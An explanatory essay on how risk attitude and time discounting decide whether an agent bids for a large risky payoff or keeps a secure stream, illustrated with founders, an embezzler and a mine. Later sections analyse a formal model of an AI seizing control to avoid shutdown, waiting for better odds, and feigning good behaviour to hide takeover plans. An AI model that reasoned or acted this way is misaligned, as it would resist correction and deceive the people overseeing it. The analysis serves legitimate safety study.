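# How risk attitude and discounting make an agent's long-run strategy ambitious or cautious

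## Background: a secure stream or a risky bid

People, firms and other agents often have to choose between a modest payoff they can count on and a risky attempt at a much larger one. An engineer thinking of leaving a salaried job to found a company faces this choice. The company might make her rich, but she would give up a steady salary and may well end up with nothing. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and what it believes. It explains such choices largely through two features of the agent's preferences: its attitude to risk and the rate at which it discounts the future, meaning how much less a payoff counts for arriving later.

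The engineer's salary is a *secure stream*, a modest payoff every period with little or no risk. Founding the company is a *bid*, a risky attempt at a much larger payoff that puts the secure stream at stake. Making the bid is the *ambitious strategy* and keeping the stream is the *cautious* one. Some writers call these strategies bold and timid, or ambitious and meek.

Earnings data do not settle which strategy is better. *The Earnings of Self-Employed Workers* (2025), a digest by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of a study of tax records, reports that average income at age 55 is $134,000 for the self-employed and $79,000 for comparable employees. Yet 57 percent of the mainly self-employed earn less than comparable employees, and this majority receives only 16 percent of all self-employment income. Hamilton's earlier *Does entrepreneurship pay?* found that people ten years into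 running a business had median earnings 35 percent below what they would have earned in paid work. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since one concerns the average and the other the median. Most self-employed people are also not starting anything that could make them rich. People with different attitudes to risk tend to disagree about a gamble like this, which pays well on average but badly for most of those who take it.

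### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

The standard theory assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*. A gamble's *expected utility* is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. One lottery in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. The expected amount of money is 50 + 40 + 90 = $180. For an agent that owns nothing else and whose utility is the square root of its money, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14.14 + 0.3 × 17.32, or about 13.02.

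Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them (independence). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it likes some mixture of A and C exactly as well as B (continuity). Utility in this sense need not be a quantity of pleasure or satisfaction.

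Continuity matters most for the engineer's choice. Let A be a successful bid, B the secure stream and C a failed bid. The probability of A in the mixture that exactly matches B is the *threshold probability*: the chance of success above which the agent prefers the bid. In terms of utilities,

threshold = [u(secure) − u(failure)] / [u(success) − u(failure)].

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, makes the same comparison using a walker who can either cross grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. De Lara's critical probability is the chance of the bad outcome, so it equals one minus the threshold above.

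An agent is *risk-neutral* over money if it ranks gambles by their expected amount alone. It is indifferent between the lottery and a sure $180, and its utility function is a straight line. A *risk-averse* agent prefers the sure $180. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk*, an agent prefers the expected amount for sure over every gamble exactly when its utility function is concave, so that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The square root is concave, and the square-root agent gets a utility of 13.42 from the sure $180, compared with an expected utility of 13.02 from the lottery.

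The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. For this agent it is 13.02 squared, or about $170, so the agent would give up about $10 of the $180 average to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent is the full $180.

The curvature of the utility function also determines how caution changes as an agent gets richer. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, connected a measure of risk aversion at a given level of wealth to the premium an agent would pay to avoid a risk. He also considered risks as a proportion of total assets. Economists mostly use two families of utility functions, one for risks stated as absolute amounts and one for risks stated as proportions of wealth.

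*Constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA) is utility of the form 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets the strength of the aversion. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar and the agent faces a coin toss to win or lose $100. It would pay about $43 to avoid the toss, whether it owned a thousand dollars or a million. CARA utility also never rises above 1, however large w becomes, so the same agent would refuse any bid with an even chance of losing $100, no matter how large the prize.

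*Constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA) is utility of the form w^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or the logarithm of w when ρ = 1. An agent with this utility has the same attitude to gambles over a given share of its wealth however rich it is. With logarithmic utility, it would pay about 13 percent of its wealth to avoid a coin toss for half of everything it owns, which is $134 if it has $1,000 and about $134,000 if it has a million. To avoid the $100 toss, it would pay $5 if it has $1,000 and half a cent if it has a million. So a CRRA agent, unlike a CARA agent, will take fixed-size gambles that it used to refuse as it grows rich. According to the MIT notes, some people find it more plausible that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, which fits CRRA better.

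Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, applied this framework to founders with venture-capital backing. In two decades of data, founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash when their company went public or was acquired, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received over a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward then calculated the venture's certainty equivalent relative to a risk-free salaried job. For a founder with CRRA utility and ρ = 2, it was only slightly above zero, so despite the high average payout, the venture was worth barely more to her than the job.

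That figure probably overstates the burden, because Hall and Woodward assumed a low salary for the whole life of the startup. Using startup pay surveys from 2015 and 2017, Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) found in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* that a founder's salary rises markedly once the company has its first product. A founder who gets that far has a decent income even if the shares end up worthless. Someone who leaves a good job to found a startup still bears a great deal of risk in the years before the first product.

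Hall and Woodward's title calls the risk of entrepreneurship "nondiversifiable," which matters because even a very risk-averse agent is close to risk-neutral about small risks. Any smooth utility function is nearly straight over small enough amounts, and the MIT notes derive from this that a risk-averse investor will always put *some* money into an asset with a positive expected return. If the engineer could found one percent of a company and keep 99 percent of her job, she would probably do it. But the bid is all or nothing, so her risk aversion has its full effect.

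The discussion so far represents risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function, because expected utility theory has no other way to represent it. Not everyone accepts this approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the theory, alongside infinite value, incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities.

### Discounting the future

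A salary arrives over many years, so the engineer also needs a way to add up payoffs at different dates. Under *exponential discounting*, a payoff *t* periods from now counts for δᵗ times as much as the same payoff today, where the *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 per year, a payoff of 100 is worth 90 now if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. An agent with δ near 1 is *patient*. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so an exponential discounter does not abandon a plan merely because time has passed.

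The *present value* of a stream is the sum of its discounted payoffs. Let V be the value of receiving s every period for ever, starting now. The agent gets s today, and from tomorrow it holds the same endless stream, which is worth δV today. So V = s + δV, and therefore

V = s/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 20. The quantity 1/(1 − δ) is the agent's *effective horizon*, the number of undiscounted periods that would add up to the same value. It is 10 periods at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Payoffs beyond the horizon still count, and at δ = 0.95 about 36 percent of the stream's value comes after the first 20 periods.

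An agent may discount for quite different reasons.

*Pure time preference* is impatience. The agent cares less about a payoff because it comes later, even if the payoff is certain to arrive.

*Risk of death or shutdown* produces the same discounting even if the agent is not impatient. If an agent survives each period with probability 0.95, a payoff ten periods away is worth 0.95¹⁰ of its face value, because that is the chance that the agent survives to receive it. De Lara interprets the discount factor this way. A δ of 0.95 corresponds to a random lifetime with a mean of 19 periods, or 20 counting the current one.

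The *return on saved resources* is a fact about the agent's opportunities. At 5 percent interest, a dollar today becomes $1.05 next year, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.05 of a dollar today. A dollar a year forever, starting now, is worth $21 today, because an agent with $21 can spend $1 now and leave $20 in the bank to earn $1 a year.

The discount factors for impatience and mortality multiply. An agent that gives next year a weight of 0.99 for its own sake, and has a 97 percent chance of living to see it, has a δ of about 0.96 and an effective horizon of about 25 years. Interest, by contrast, applies only to things an agent can save. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at the market rate should take whichever guaranteed income has the higher market value, and her impatience should affect only when she spends it. Unlike impatience, mortality is often within an agent's influence, and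 a bid may make death or shutdown more or less likely.

### The reference example

In a simplified version of the engineer's choice, an agent can either keep a secure payoff of 1 per period forever or make a one-time bid now. The bid pays 3 per period forever with probability p and nothing otherwise.

For a risk-neutral agent the secure stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). A successful bid is worth 3/(1 − δ) and a failed one is worth 0, so the bid has an expected value of 3p/(1 − δ). The agent prefers the bid when

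3p/(1 − δ) > 1/(1 − δ), that is, when p > 1/3.

The discount factor cancels out. The secure stream is worth 2 and the successful bid 6 at δ = 0.5, and they are worth 100 and 300 at δ = 0.99, so the threshold is one third in both cases.

Patience alone does not make an agent more ambitious. A patient agent gives more weight to the long-run gains from a successful bid, but the secure stream lasts just as long, so patience raises what the agent stands to lose by the same factor as what it stands to win.

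The cancelling depends on both streams starting at once, never ending, and having the same δ. If the prize arrives late, or if success changes the agent's chance of survival, δ affects the comparison. It can also do so if the agent is risk-averse over its *lifetime total*, the discounted sum of everything it receives.

A risk-averse agent takes the bid only if its chance of success is better than one in three. But an agent can keep the secure stream without being risk-averse, although everyday descriptions of risk attitudes make it easy to assume otherwise. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on AI systems that act with little supervision, describes a risk-averse agent as one that prefers "a high chance of a decent outcome" to a smaller chance of a better one. At p = 0.3, a risk-neutral agent has that preference too, because the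 bid is worth 0.9 per period on average and the secure stream is worth 1.

"Ambitious" therefore describes a strategy relative to the available options, not a trait of character. A risk-neutral agent with a 40 percent chance of success makes the bid when the secure payoff is 1. If the secure payoff rises to 1.5, the threshold rises to one half, and the same agent, with the same preferences, declines the bid.

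Something like the reverse seems to have happened to American software founders after 2006, when cloud computing arrived and startups could get to a first product sooner. In Ewens and colleagues' model, this made founding a company attractive to another 64,000 people earning over $225,000 a year. LinkedIn career histories also suggest an increase. The estimated number of founders who had previously earned that much rose by over 70 percent in internet, software and related fields, but changed little in industries where the time to a first product stayed the same. Founding a company had become less risky, which could explain the increase even if none of these people had become bolder.

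## Discounting alone: why patience can favour either strategy

The discount factor dropped out of the reference example because the secure stream and the prize began on the same day and both lasted forever. Few real choices are like this. A founder may work for years before her company pays anything, while an embezzler gets the money immediately and may lose his job later. When gains and losses fall at different dates, patience can either encourage or discourage bidding, even for a risk-neutral agent.

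### A prize that arrives late

Suppose a bid pays nothing for k periods and then, if it succeeds, pays B per period forever. From the start, the agent gives up a secure stream of s per period, worth s/(1 − δ). The prize is an endless stream too, but it begins k periods from now, so today it is worth only δᵏB/(1 − δ). With a chance of success p, the agent bids when

pδᵏB/(1 − δ) > s/(1 − δ), that is, when p > s/(δᵏB).

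If the secure payoff is 1 per period and the prize is 10 per period after a delay of ten periods, the threshold probability at δ = 0.99 is about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 that would be enough if the prize came at once. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.29. At δ = 0.7 the formula gives 3.5, which is more than 1, so the agent would keep the secure stream even if the bid were certain to succeed. With these payoffs, an engineer who thinks her company has a one-in-five chance of success should found it if her δ is above 0.93 and otherwise keep her job.

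Shortening the delay makes the most difference to impatient agents. If the prize comes after five periods instead of ten, the threshold at δ = 0.99 hardly moves, but an agent with δ = 0.7 goes from never pursuing the prize to pursuing it above a threshold of 0.59. Some of the software founders whom cloud computing drew in may have held back before only because they were unwilling to wait.

Patience matters even more if the agent can go back. Suppose the engineer's employer offers her a year's leave, and one year is enough to show whether the company will pay 3 per year forever or nothing. If it will pay nothing, she returns to her salary of 1. Trying costs her 1 − 3p in expected pay this year, and with probability p it raises her pay by 2 in every later year. She should try when

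p > (1 − δ)/(3 − δ).

An agent that cares only about the present needs a chance of one in three, as in the reference example. A chance of 0.2 is enough at δ = 0.5, and about 0.024 at δ = 0.95.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the general version of this rule for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between an option with a known payoff and one whose payoff it can learn only by trying it. If the good outcome pays 1, the agent should try the risky option whenever the safe one pays less than p/(1 − δ + δp). This threshold, called the risky option's *Gittins index*, is higher than p for any agent that cares about the future at all, and the gap is the value of the information gained by trying the option.

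One trial may not show whether a risky option is good. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) proves that a more patient agent experiments for longer with each risky option, as long as trying one option reveals nothing about the others. Giving up early can be a lasting mistake, because the agent learns nothing about the risky option while taking the safe one. In De Lara's snake example, a walker who switches to the detour never goes back to the grass, since from the detour he cannot learn whether the grass ever had a snake in it. An impatient agent can therefore permanently abandon a good risky option after an unlucky start.

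### A gain now and a loss later

An accountant can steal three years' pay tonight. He will keep the money whatever happens, but there is an even chance that his employer finds out and dismisses him, and then he loses his salary from next year on. More generally, an agent can grab an amount g at once and will then, with probability q, lose a secure stream of s from the next period onward. Seen from today, the stream from next period on is worth δs/(1 − δ), so the agent grabs if

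g > qδs/(1 − δ).

With g = 3, q = 0.5 and s = 1, the two sides are equal at δ = 6/7, or about 0.86. The accountant steals if he is less patient than that and refrains if he is more patient. At δ = 0.5 the expected loss is only half a year's pay, while at δ = 0.99 it is almost fifty years' pay.

An accountant with δ = 0.9 will steal only if he has at least a two-in-three chance of getting away with it, and one with δ = 0.99 needs a chance of about 97 percent. One with δ below 0.75 would steal even if he were certain to lose his job. The same inequality determines whether the threat of punishment deters cheating among players who meet repeatedly.

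Patience favours caution here only because the agent cannot take the gain without the loss. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a project that makes money at first and then loses a larger amount. If the agent has to take the whole project or none of it, an impatient agent may accept it and a patient one may refuse. But if the agent can leave at any time, both will take the early profits and quit before the losses begin. The accountant cannot avoid the later loss by quitting, because he will already have stolen.

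Debts and pollution work in the same way. Quah and Strulovici cite an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which the more patient agent stops polluting earlier because it gives more weight to the eventual damage. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an agent should postpone a loss as long as the loss grows at a rate below the agent's discount rate. Someone who discounts at 5 percent a year will therefore never pay off a debt that grows at 3 percent, even though it more than quadruples in fifty years, while someone who discounts at 1 percent will pay it at once. Tannira and Bettencourt call this endless postponement seemingly rational but ruinous.

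### Paying to remove a threat to one's own future

An agent may discount a late prize or a late loss because it is impatient or because it may not survive until then. The reason matters only if the agent can change its chance of survival. Let γ be the weight the agent puts on the next period if it is sure to survive, and let p now be its chance of death or shutdown in each period. Its overall discount factor is then δ = γ(1 − p). Removing the threat raises δ to γ.

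The value of removing a risk of death depends heavily on γ. *Time is money* (Mell, Baumard and André, 2019) cites data from 53 countries in which people discounted payoffs by 46 percent over one year, although the average risk of dying in a year was only 0.148 percent. At that discount rate, γ is 0.54, and removing the entire risk of death would raise the value of a steady income by about 0.2 percent. Removing the same risk would raise it by 15 percent at γ = 0.99 and by almost 150 percent at γ = 0.999.

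Mortality therefore explains very little of how people discount. Mell and colleagues suggest that much of the rest comes from what people lose by waiting. Someone who receives a resource today can start building on it, and people who own little have the most to gain from that. Much of what looks like impatience in the poor may be a sensible response to that loss.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies the idea of removing a threat to an AI that humans might switch off. The AI earns a reward r at every time step, and at every step humans shut it down with probability p. If it lets this continue, its expected reward is

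r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The alternative is to seize control. The AI then loses C in reward once, earns nothing during the step in which it acts, and after that earns r per step forever with no risk of shutdown. This is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI does better by seizing control if C is less than about 49 steps of reward.

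The takeover gives the AI a longer future but no more reward per step. At p = 0.01, humans shut it down after 100 steps on average, so staying can never be worth more than 100r, however patient the AI is. But the value of a future without shutdown grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Unlike in the reference example, patience here mostly raises the value of taking over.

Saklakov proves that for any positive p and any finite C there is exactly one critical value of γ, and that the AI seizes control only if its γ is higher. When C = 0, this value is 1/(1 + √p), or about 0.91 at p = 0.01. A less patient AI would not take control even with C = 0, because it would still lose one step's reward. At γ = 0.5, even a shutdown risk of 50 percent per step does not make a takeover worthwhile.

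Proposals to build AIs that discount steeply rely on this effect. But steep discounting also makes an agent more willing to take a gain now despite later losses, like the accountant who steals tonight and loses his salary later.

#### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the takeover always succeeds. Without it, suppose that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. It then needs a chance of success of at least the value of staying divided by the value of a successful takeover. For p = 0.01, r = 1 and C = 0, the results are:

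| γ | Value of staying | Value of a successful takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | never worthwhile |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 0.09 |

At γ = 0.99, an AI that chooses confrontation in Saklakov's model would not do so if its chance of success were below about one half. At γ = 0.999, it would attempt confrontation with a one-in-ten chance. Adding the possibility of failure makes the AI more cautious at every level of patience, but greater patience still makes it more willing to confront.

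This is because the benefit of a takeover attempt comes late. With a 51 percent chance of success, the AI expects 0.51 per step after an attempt. If it stays, it expects almost 1 per step at first, but this falls by one percent per step because humans are increasingly likely to have shut it down. Staying therefore has the higher expected value per step for about the first 67 steps, and the takeover attempt has the higher value after that.

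The shutdown risk matters as much as patience. If humans shut the AI down with probability only 0.001 per step, an AI with γ = 0.99 needs a 92 percent chance of success instead of 51 percent. Saklakov treats the shutdown probability as fixed and known, so the AI in the model cannot lower it by behaving well.

An AI that was unsure about p would also be more cautious. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is still 0.01, but staying is now worth about 63r instead of 50r, because the AI gains more if the risk is low than it loses if the risk is high. The chance of success it needs rises from 0.51 to 0.63. Tannira and Bettencourt use the same kind of averaging to explain why an agent with an uncertain risk of death discounts distant payoffs less steeply than near ones.

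Saklakov also claims, much more broadly, that an AI whose reward contains no penalty for harming humans will want to take control under almost any reward function. The paper only sketches a proof, based on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal behaviour avoiding states, such as shutdown, that cut off future options. The claim also conflicts with the paper's own formulas, in which an AI with a low enough γ or a high enough C prefers to stay. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to using the theorem to predict behaviour, arguing that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of what an agent with its actual values will do.

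The opposite result, that an aligned AI never seizes control, is true almost by definition, because Saklakov represents alignment as a cost C so large that nothing could outweigh it.

The link between patience and resisting shutdown does not depend on this one model. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button and proves that more patient agents will give up more to do so. An agent's other preferences determine whether it makes this sacrifice to keep running or to be shut down.

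Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that some natural responses to the argument reject this assumption. He also argues that an agent may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that conflict with staying switched on. In Saklakov's model, such goals would raise C, but a patient enough AI would still override any finite C. We cannot tell from the algebra whether a real system would trade off its goals this way.

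### The option to wait

Saklakov's AI either seizes control immediately or never does. This is correct given the assumptions. If the chance of success and the losses from trying never change, an AI that will ever want to take control should do it now, before humans shut it down. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting could raise the chance of success or reduce the losses, but doesn't analyse that case. An agent that is learning, saving or gaining allies can often expect better odds later, so it has to choose between trying now, trying later and never trying.

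Suppose the secure stream pays 1 per period and a successful bid pays 10 per period, starting at once. The chance of success is 0.3 today and will be 0.6 in five periods. Bidding today is worth 3/(1 − δ), three times as much as keeping the secure stream forever. If the agent waits, it collects the secure payoff for five periods and then makes a bid worth 6/(1 − δ). In total, waiting is worth

(1 − δ⁵)/(1 − δ) + 6δ⁵/(1 − δ) = (1 + 5δ⁵)/(1 − δ).

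This is more than 3/(1 − δ) when δ is above 0.83. An agent with δ = 0.7 bids today and has a 70 percent chance of ending up with nothing. An agent with δ = 0.95 waits, which cuts that chance to 40 percent. An observer who saw only the first five periods would think the impatient agent bold and the patient one timid, but the patient agent also prefers bidding to keeping the secure stream forever.

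The agent should watch the *surplus*, the amount by which the bid's expected payoff per period exceeds the secure one. In the example, it grows from 2 to 5. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts, and to act when the two rates are equal. If the surplus starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year, an agent that discounts at 10 percent a year should bid after ten years, and one that discounts at 5 percent after twenty.

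Quah and Strulovici prove, in a very general setting, that a more patient agent stops an activity later. The agent must be free to stop at any time, and the payoff from stopping must never be negative, but all the payoffs can be random. Here the activity is collecting the secure stream while the odds improve, and the agent stops by making the bid.

The result depends on the agent having no control over how quickly its odds improve. If an agent can speed this up by accepting a loss, a patient one may be more willing to do so and may therefore bid sooner. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, the patient agent accepts a small early loss to reach a profitable phase faster, and as a result finishes the whole project first.

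A delay between the bid and the prize can also reverse the order, so that the impatient agent bids later than the patient one. In the earlier example, the prize of 10 per period arrives ten periods after the bid. If the chance of success is 0.3 today and 0.6 in sixty periods, an agent with δ = 0.98 bids today, because sixty periods is too long to wait for better odds. An agent with δ = 0.85 needs a chance of at least 0.51 to give up its secure stream for such a distant prize, so it waits and bids in sixty periods.

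When humans may shut an AI down, waiting also gives them more time to do so. An extremely patient AI can almost ignore the reward it earns while it waits, so it weighs the growth in its odds of success against the risk of shutdown. If that risk is 1 percent per step (p = 0.01), an AI with a 50 percent chance of success now should wait ten steps only if its chance will then be above about 55 percent. With p = 0.05, its chance would have to be above about 84 percent. A higher risk of shutdown therefore makes a patient AI act sooner and accept worse odds.

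*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that wants to tamper with its own reward signal to give itself the maximum reward forever. Humans would shut it down if they discovered the tampering, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Meanwhile, it might pursue its assigned reward only to avoid suspicion. If that is right, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of a cautious strategy, because an AI that meant to keep its secure stream of reward forever would behave the same as one waiting for a better chance of taking over.

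### Which lies further off, the prize or the loss

For a risk-neutral agent, the effect of patience depends on when the bid's expected payoff is above or below the secure stream's. If the bid's is lower at first and higher later, the prize comes later than the loss, and patience favours the bid. If it is higher at first and lower later, the loss comes later, and patience favours the secure stream. In either case, the agent's preference switches at no more than one value of δ. If the same strategy has the higher expected payoff in every period, as in the reference example, patience does not affect the choice.

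The differences can also change sign more than once. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, returns 230 the next period and costs 132 to clean up the period after that. Opening it is worthwhile only if δ is between about 0.83 and 0.91. A less patient owner gives the 230 too little weight to justify spending 100 now, while the clean-up cost deters a more patient one. If the owner could walk away before the clean-up, she would open the mine at any δ above 0.43, and greater patience would make it more attractive.

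## Risk aversion over each payoff and over the lifetime total

The mine's owner is risk-neutral, so she gets the same answer whether she judges her payoffs one period at a time or adds them up first. The order matters for a risk-averse agent, which may dislike uncertainty about each period's payoff or about its lifetime total. Economists call both attitudes risk aversion, but two agents that differ only in which one they have can make opposite choices about the same bid.

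A *per-period agent* applies a concave utility function u to each payoff xₜ and then adds up the discounted utilities. It maximises the expected value of

Σ δᵗu(xₜ).

A *lifetime-total agent* adds up the discounted payoffs first and then applies a concave utility function φ, once, to the sum. It maximises the expected value of

φ(Σ δᵗxₜ).

### Two conditions on streams of payoffs

Both agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. They differ in how they treat payoffs at different dates.

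The per-period agent cares only about the odds at each date separately. Decision theorists call this condition *additive independence*. Suppose a coin toss settles an agent's pay for two years, and ignore discounting. Under a split arrangement, the toss decides which year pays 3 and which pays nothing. Under an all-or-nothing arrangement, both years pay 3 or neither does. Each year has a 50% chance of paying 3 under both arrangements, so the per-period agent is indifferent. The lifetime-total agent prefers the split because it guarantees a total of 3, while the all-or-nothing arrangement gives an even chance of 6 or 0.

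The lifetime-total agent must be indifferent between two certain streams with the same discounted total. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 this year and 1 next year has a total of 1.9, as does a payoff of 1.9 this year and nothing next year. A per-period agent with square-root utility values the even stream at 1.90 and the uneven one at only 1.38, although neither involves any risk. The same utility function determines its aversion to both risk and unevenness, so it cannot have more of one without more of the other. For this reason, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, describe the additive form as a convenient assumption with counter-intuitive implications.

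Only a risk-neutral agent meets both conditions, because a utility function must be a straight line to give the same ranking whether it is applied to each payoff before adding or to the total.

Both models can satisfy a weaker condition, *risk independence*, so it does not separate them. Keeney (1971) studied this condition in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*. It holds when the amount an agent would give up to avoid a gamble over one good does not depend on how much it has of the others. If payoffs in different years are treated as different goods, the per-period agent satisfies risk independence, and so does a lifetime-total agent with CARA utility. The CARA agent's utility falls short of its maximum by e^(−αx₀) × e^(−αδx₁) × …, a product with one factor for each date. Payoffs at other dates therefore only rescale this shortfall and do not change how much the agent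 would give up to avoid a gamble over one date's payoff.

Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a type of risk aversion that can exist only when an agent cares about more than one good. With two goods, an agent with this risk aversion prefers an even chance of getting a lot of one good and little of the other, or the reverse, to an even chance of getting a lot of both or little of both. Of the three separable forms of utility he considered, only the "negative multiplicative form" has this property, so the additive form lacks it. CARA utility over a lifetime total is a case of the negative multiplicative form.

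### Square roots and logarithms

The reference example sets a secure 1 per period against a chance p of 3 per period. For a per-period agent the discount factor cancels, as it did under risk neutrality, and the threshold is

[u(1) − u(0)] / [u(3) − u(0)].

With square-root utility this is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The agent turns down a bid with a 50% chance of success, which a risk-neutral agent would take.

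For the lifetime-total agent, the secure stream provides a total of L = 1/(1 − δ). Success provides 3L and failure provides 0, so the threshold is [φ(L) − φ(0)] / [φ(3L) − φ(0)]. If φ is the square root, this is √L/√(3L), which is again 0.58 at every δ. Greater patience multiplies every possible total by the same factor, which does not affect the choice of an agent with CRRA utility.

With logarithmic utility, neither agent bids unless success is certain. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny probability of ending up with nothing outweighs any prize. The same is true of CRRA utility with any ρ above 1. This result holds only if failure leaves the agent with exactly nothing. If a failed bidder still receives 0.1 per period, the threshold with logarithmic utility is 0.68, and if she receives 0.01, it is 0.81. An engineer who can find another job, even a poor one, does not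 need to be certain that her company will succeed.

The discount factor also no longer cancels out of the threshold when a lifetime-total agent starts with savings. Suppose it has savings of 10, which count towards its total whatever happens. With logarithmic utility, its threshold is ln[(10 + L)/10] / ln[(10 + 3L)/10], which is 0.39 at δ = 0.5, 0.50 at δ = 0.9 and 0.70 at δ = 0.99. The savings cushion an impatient agent better because they are larger relative to its discounted future income.

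### Why a patient agent can be more cautious

CARA utility makes patience matter even without savings. Let α be 0.1, where one unit is a single period's secure payoff. This is mild risk aversion: to avoid a coin toss today to win or lose a full year's salary, the agent would give up about 5 percent of a year's salary. Applied to the lifetime total, it gives a threshold of

(1 − e^(−0.1L)) / (1 − e^(−0.3L)).

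The thresholds for CARA utility with α = 0.1 are:

| δ | Lifetime total of the secure stream | Threshold, per-period agent | Threshold, lifetime-total agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.99995 |

At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the per-period agent makes the bid, but the lifetime-total agent keeps the secure stream. At δ = 0.99, the lifetime-total agent will not bid if the chance of failure exceeds about one in 22,000.

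The patient agent is more cautious because it has more to lose. At δ = 0.5 it chooses between a sure total of 2 and a gamble between 6 and 0. At δ = 0.99 it chooses between a sure 100 and a gamble between 300 and 0, and under CARA utility its absolute risk aversion stays the same even though it is, in a sense, richer. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives an approximation for CARA utility in which the certainty equivalent of a modest risk is roughly its mean minus α/2 times its variance. When patience doubles L, the bid's expected gain over the secure stream doubles but the bid's variance quadruples. Patience does not make the per-period agent more cautious in this way, because it judges each period's 3 or 0 separately and the size of a single payoff does not depend on δ.

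A bigger prize hardly lowers the threshold either. CARA utility has a maximum of 1, and at δ = 0.9 the secure stream already provides 0.63 of it, so the threshold cannot fall below 0.63 however large the prize is. With the original prize of 3, it is 0.67. An agent with square-root utility over the lifetime total has no such limit, and will accept a one-in-ten chance of a prize above 100 per period.

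All this assumes that α stays the same as δ changes. Two agents with the same α agree about any gamble that pays out today, so in that sense they are equally risk-averse. An alternative is to apply the utility function to the average payoff per period, which is (1 − δ) times the total. The secure stream's average is 1 at every δ, and the threshold would stay at 0.37. But then an agent with δ = 0.99 would be only a hundredth as risk-averse about today's gambles as an agent with δ = 0. Both conventions are acceptable, but whether patience makes CARA agents cautious depends on which one is used.

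### One toss for life or a fresh toss every period

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares two gambles. In the first, a single coin toss decides whether the agent consumes 1 in every period or 0 in every period. In the second, a new toss each period decides between 1 and 0. The agent's choice between the gambles shows whether it is risk averse over each payoff or over the lifetime total.

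The per-period agent is indifferent, because every period has an even chance of a 1 under both gambles. The lifetime-total agent prefers fresh tosses, because good and bad periods partly offset each other. At δ = 0.9 both gambles have an average total of 5, but the standard deviation is 5 with a single toss and about 1.15 with fresh ones. With CARA utility and α = 0.1, the certainty equivalent is 3.8 for the single toss and 4.9 for fresh tosses. The gap is wider for a more patient agent. At δ = 0.99 the average total is 50, and the certainty equivalent is about 7 for the single toss and 49 for fresh tosses.

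Economists call this preference *correlation aversion*, meaning that the agent dislikes it when good periods go with other good periods and bad periods with other bad ones. Stanca places the idea in a literature on risk aversion over several goods that Kihlstrom and Mirman began in 1974, and also cites de Finetti's work from 1952. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extended Richard's results to a much wider range of utility functions. In *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, Bommier (2007) then applied the idea to consumption over time and showed that correlation aversion depends in a simple way on the difference between an agent's aversion to risk and its aversion to uneven consumption.

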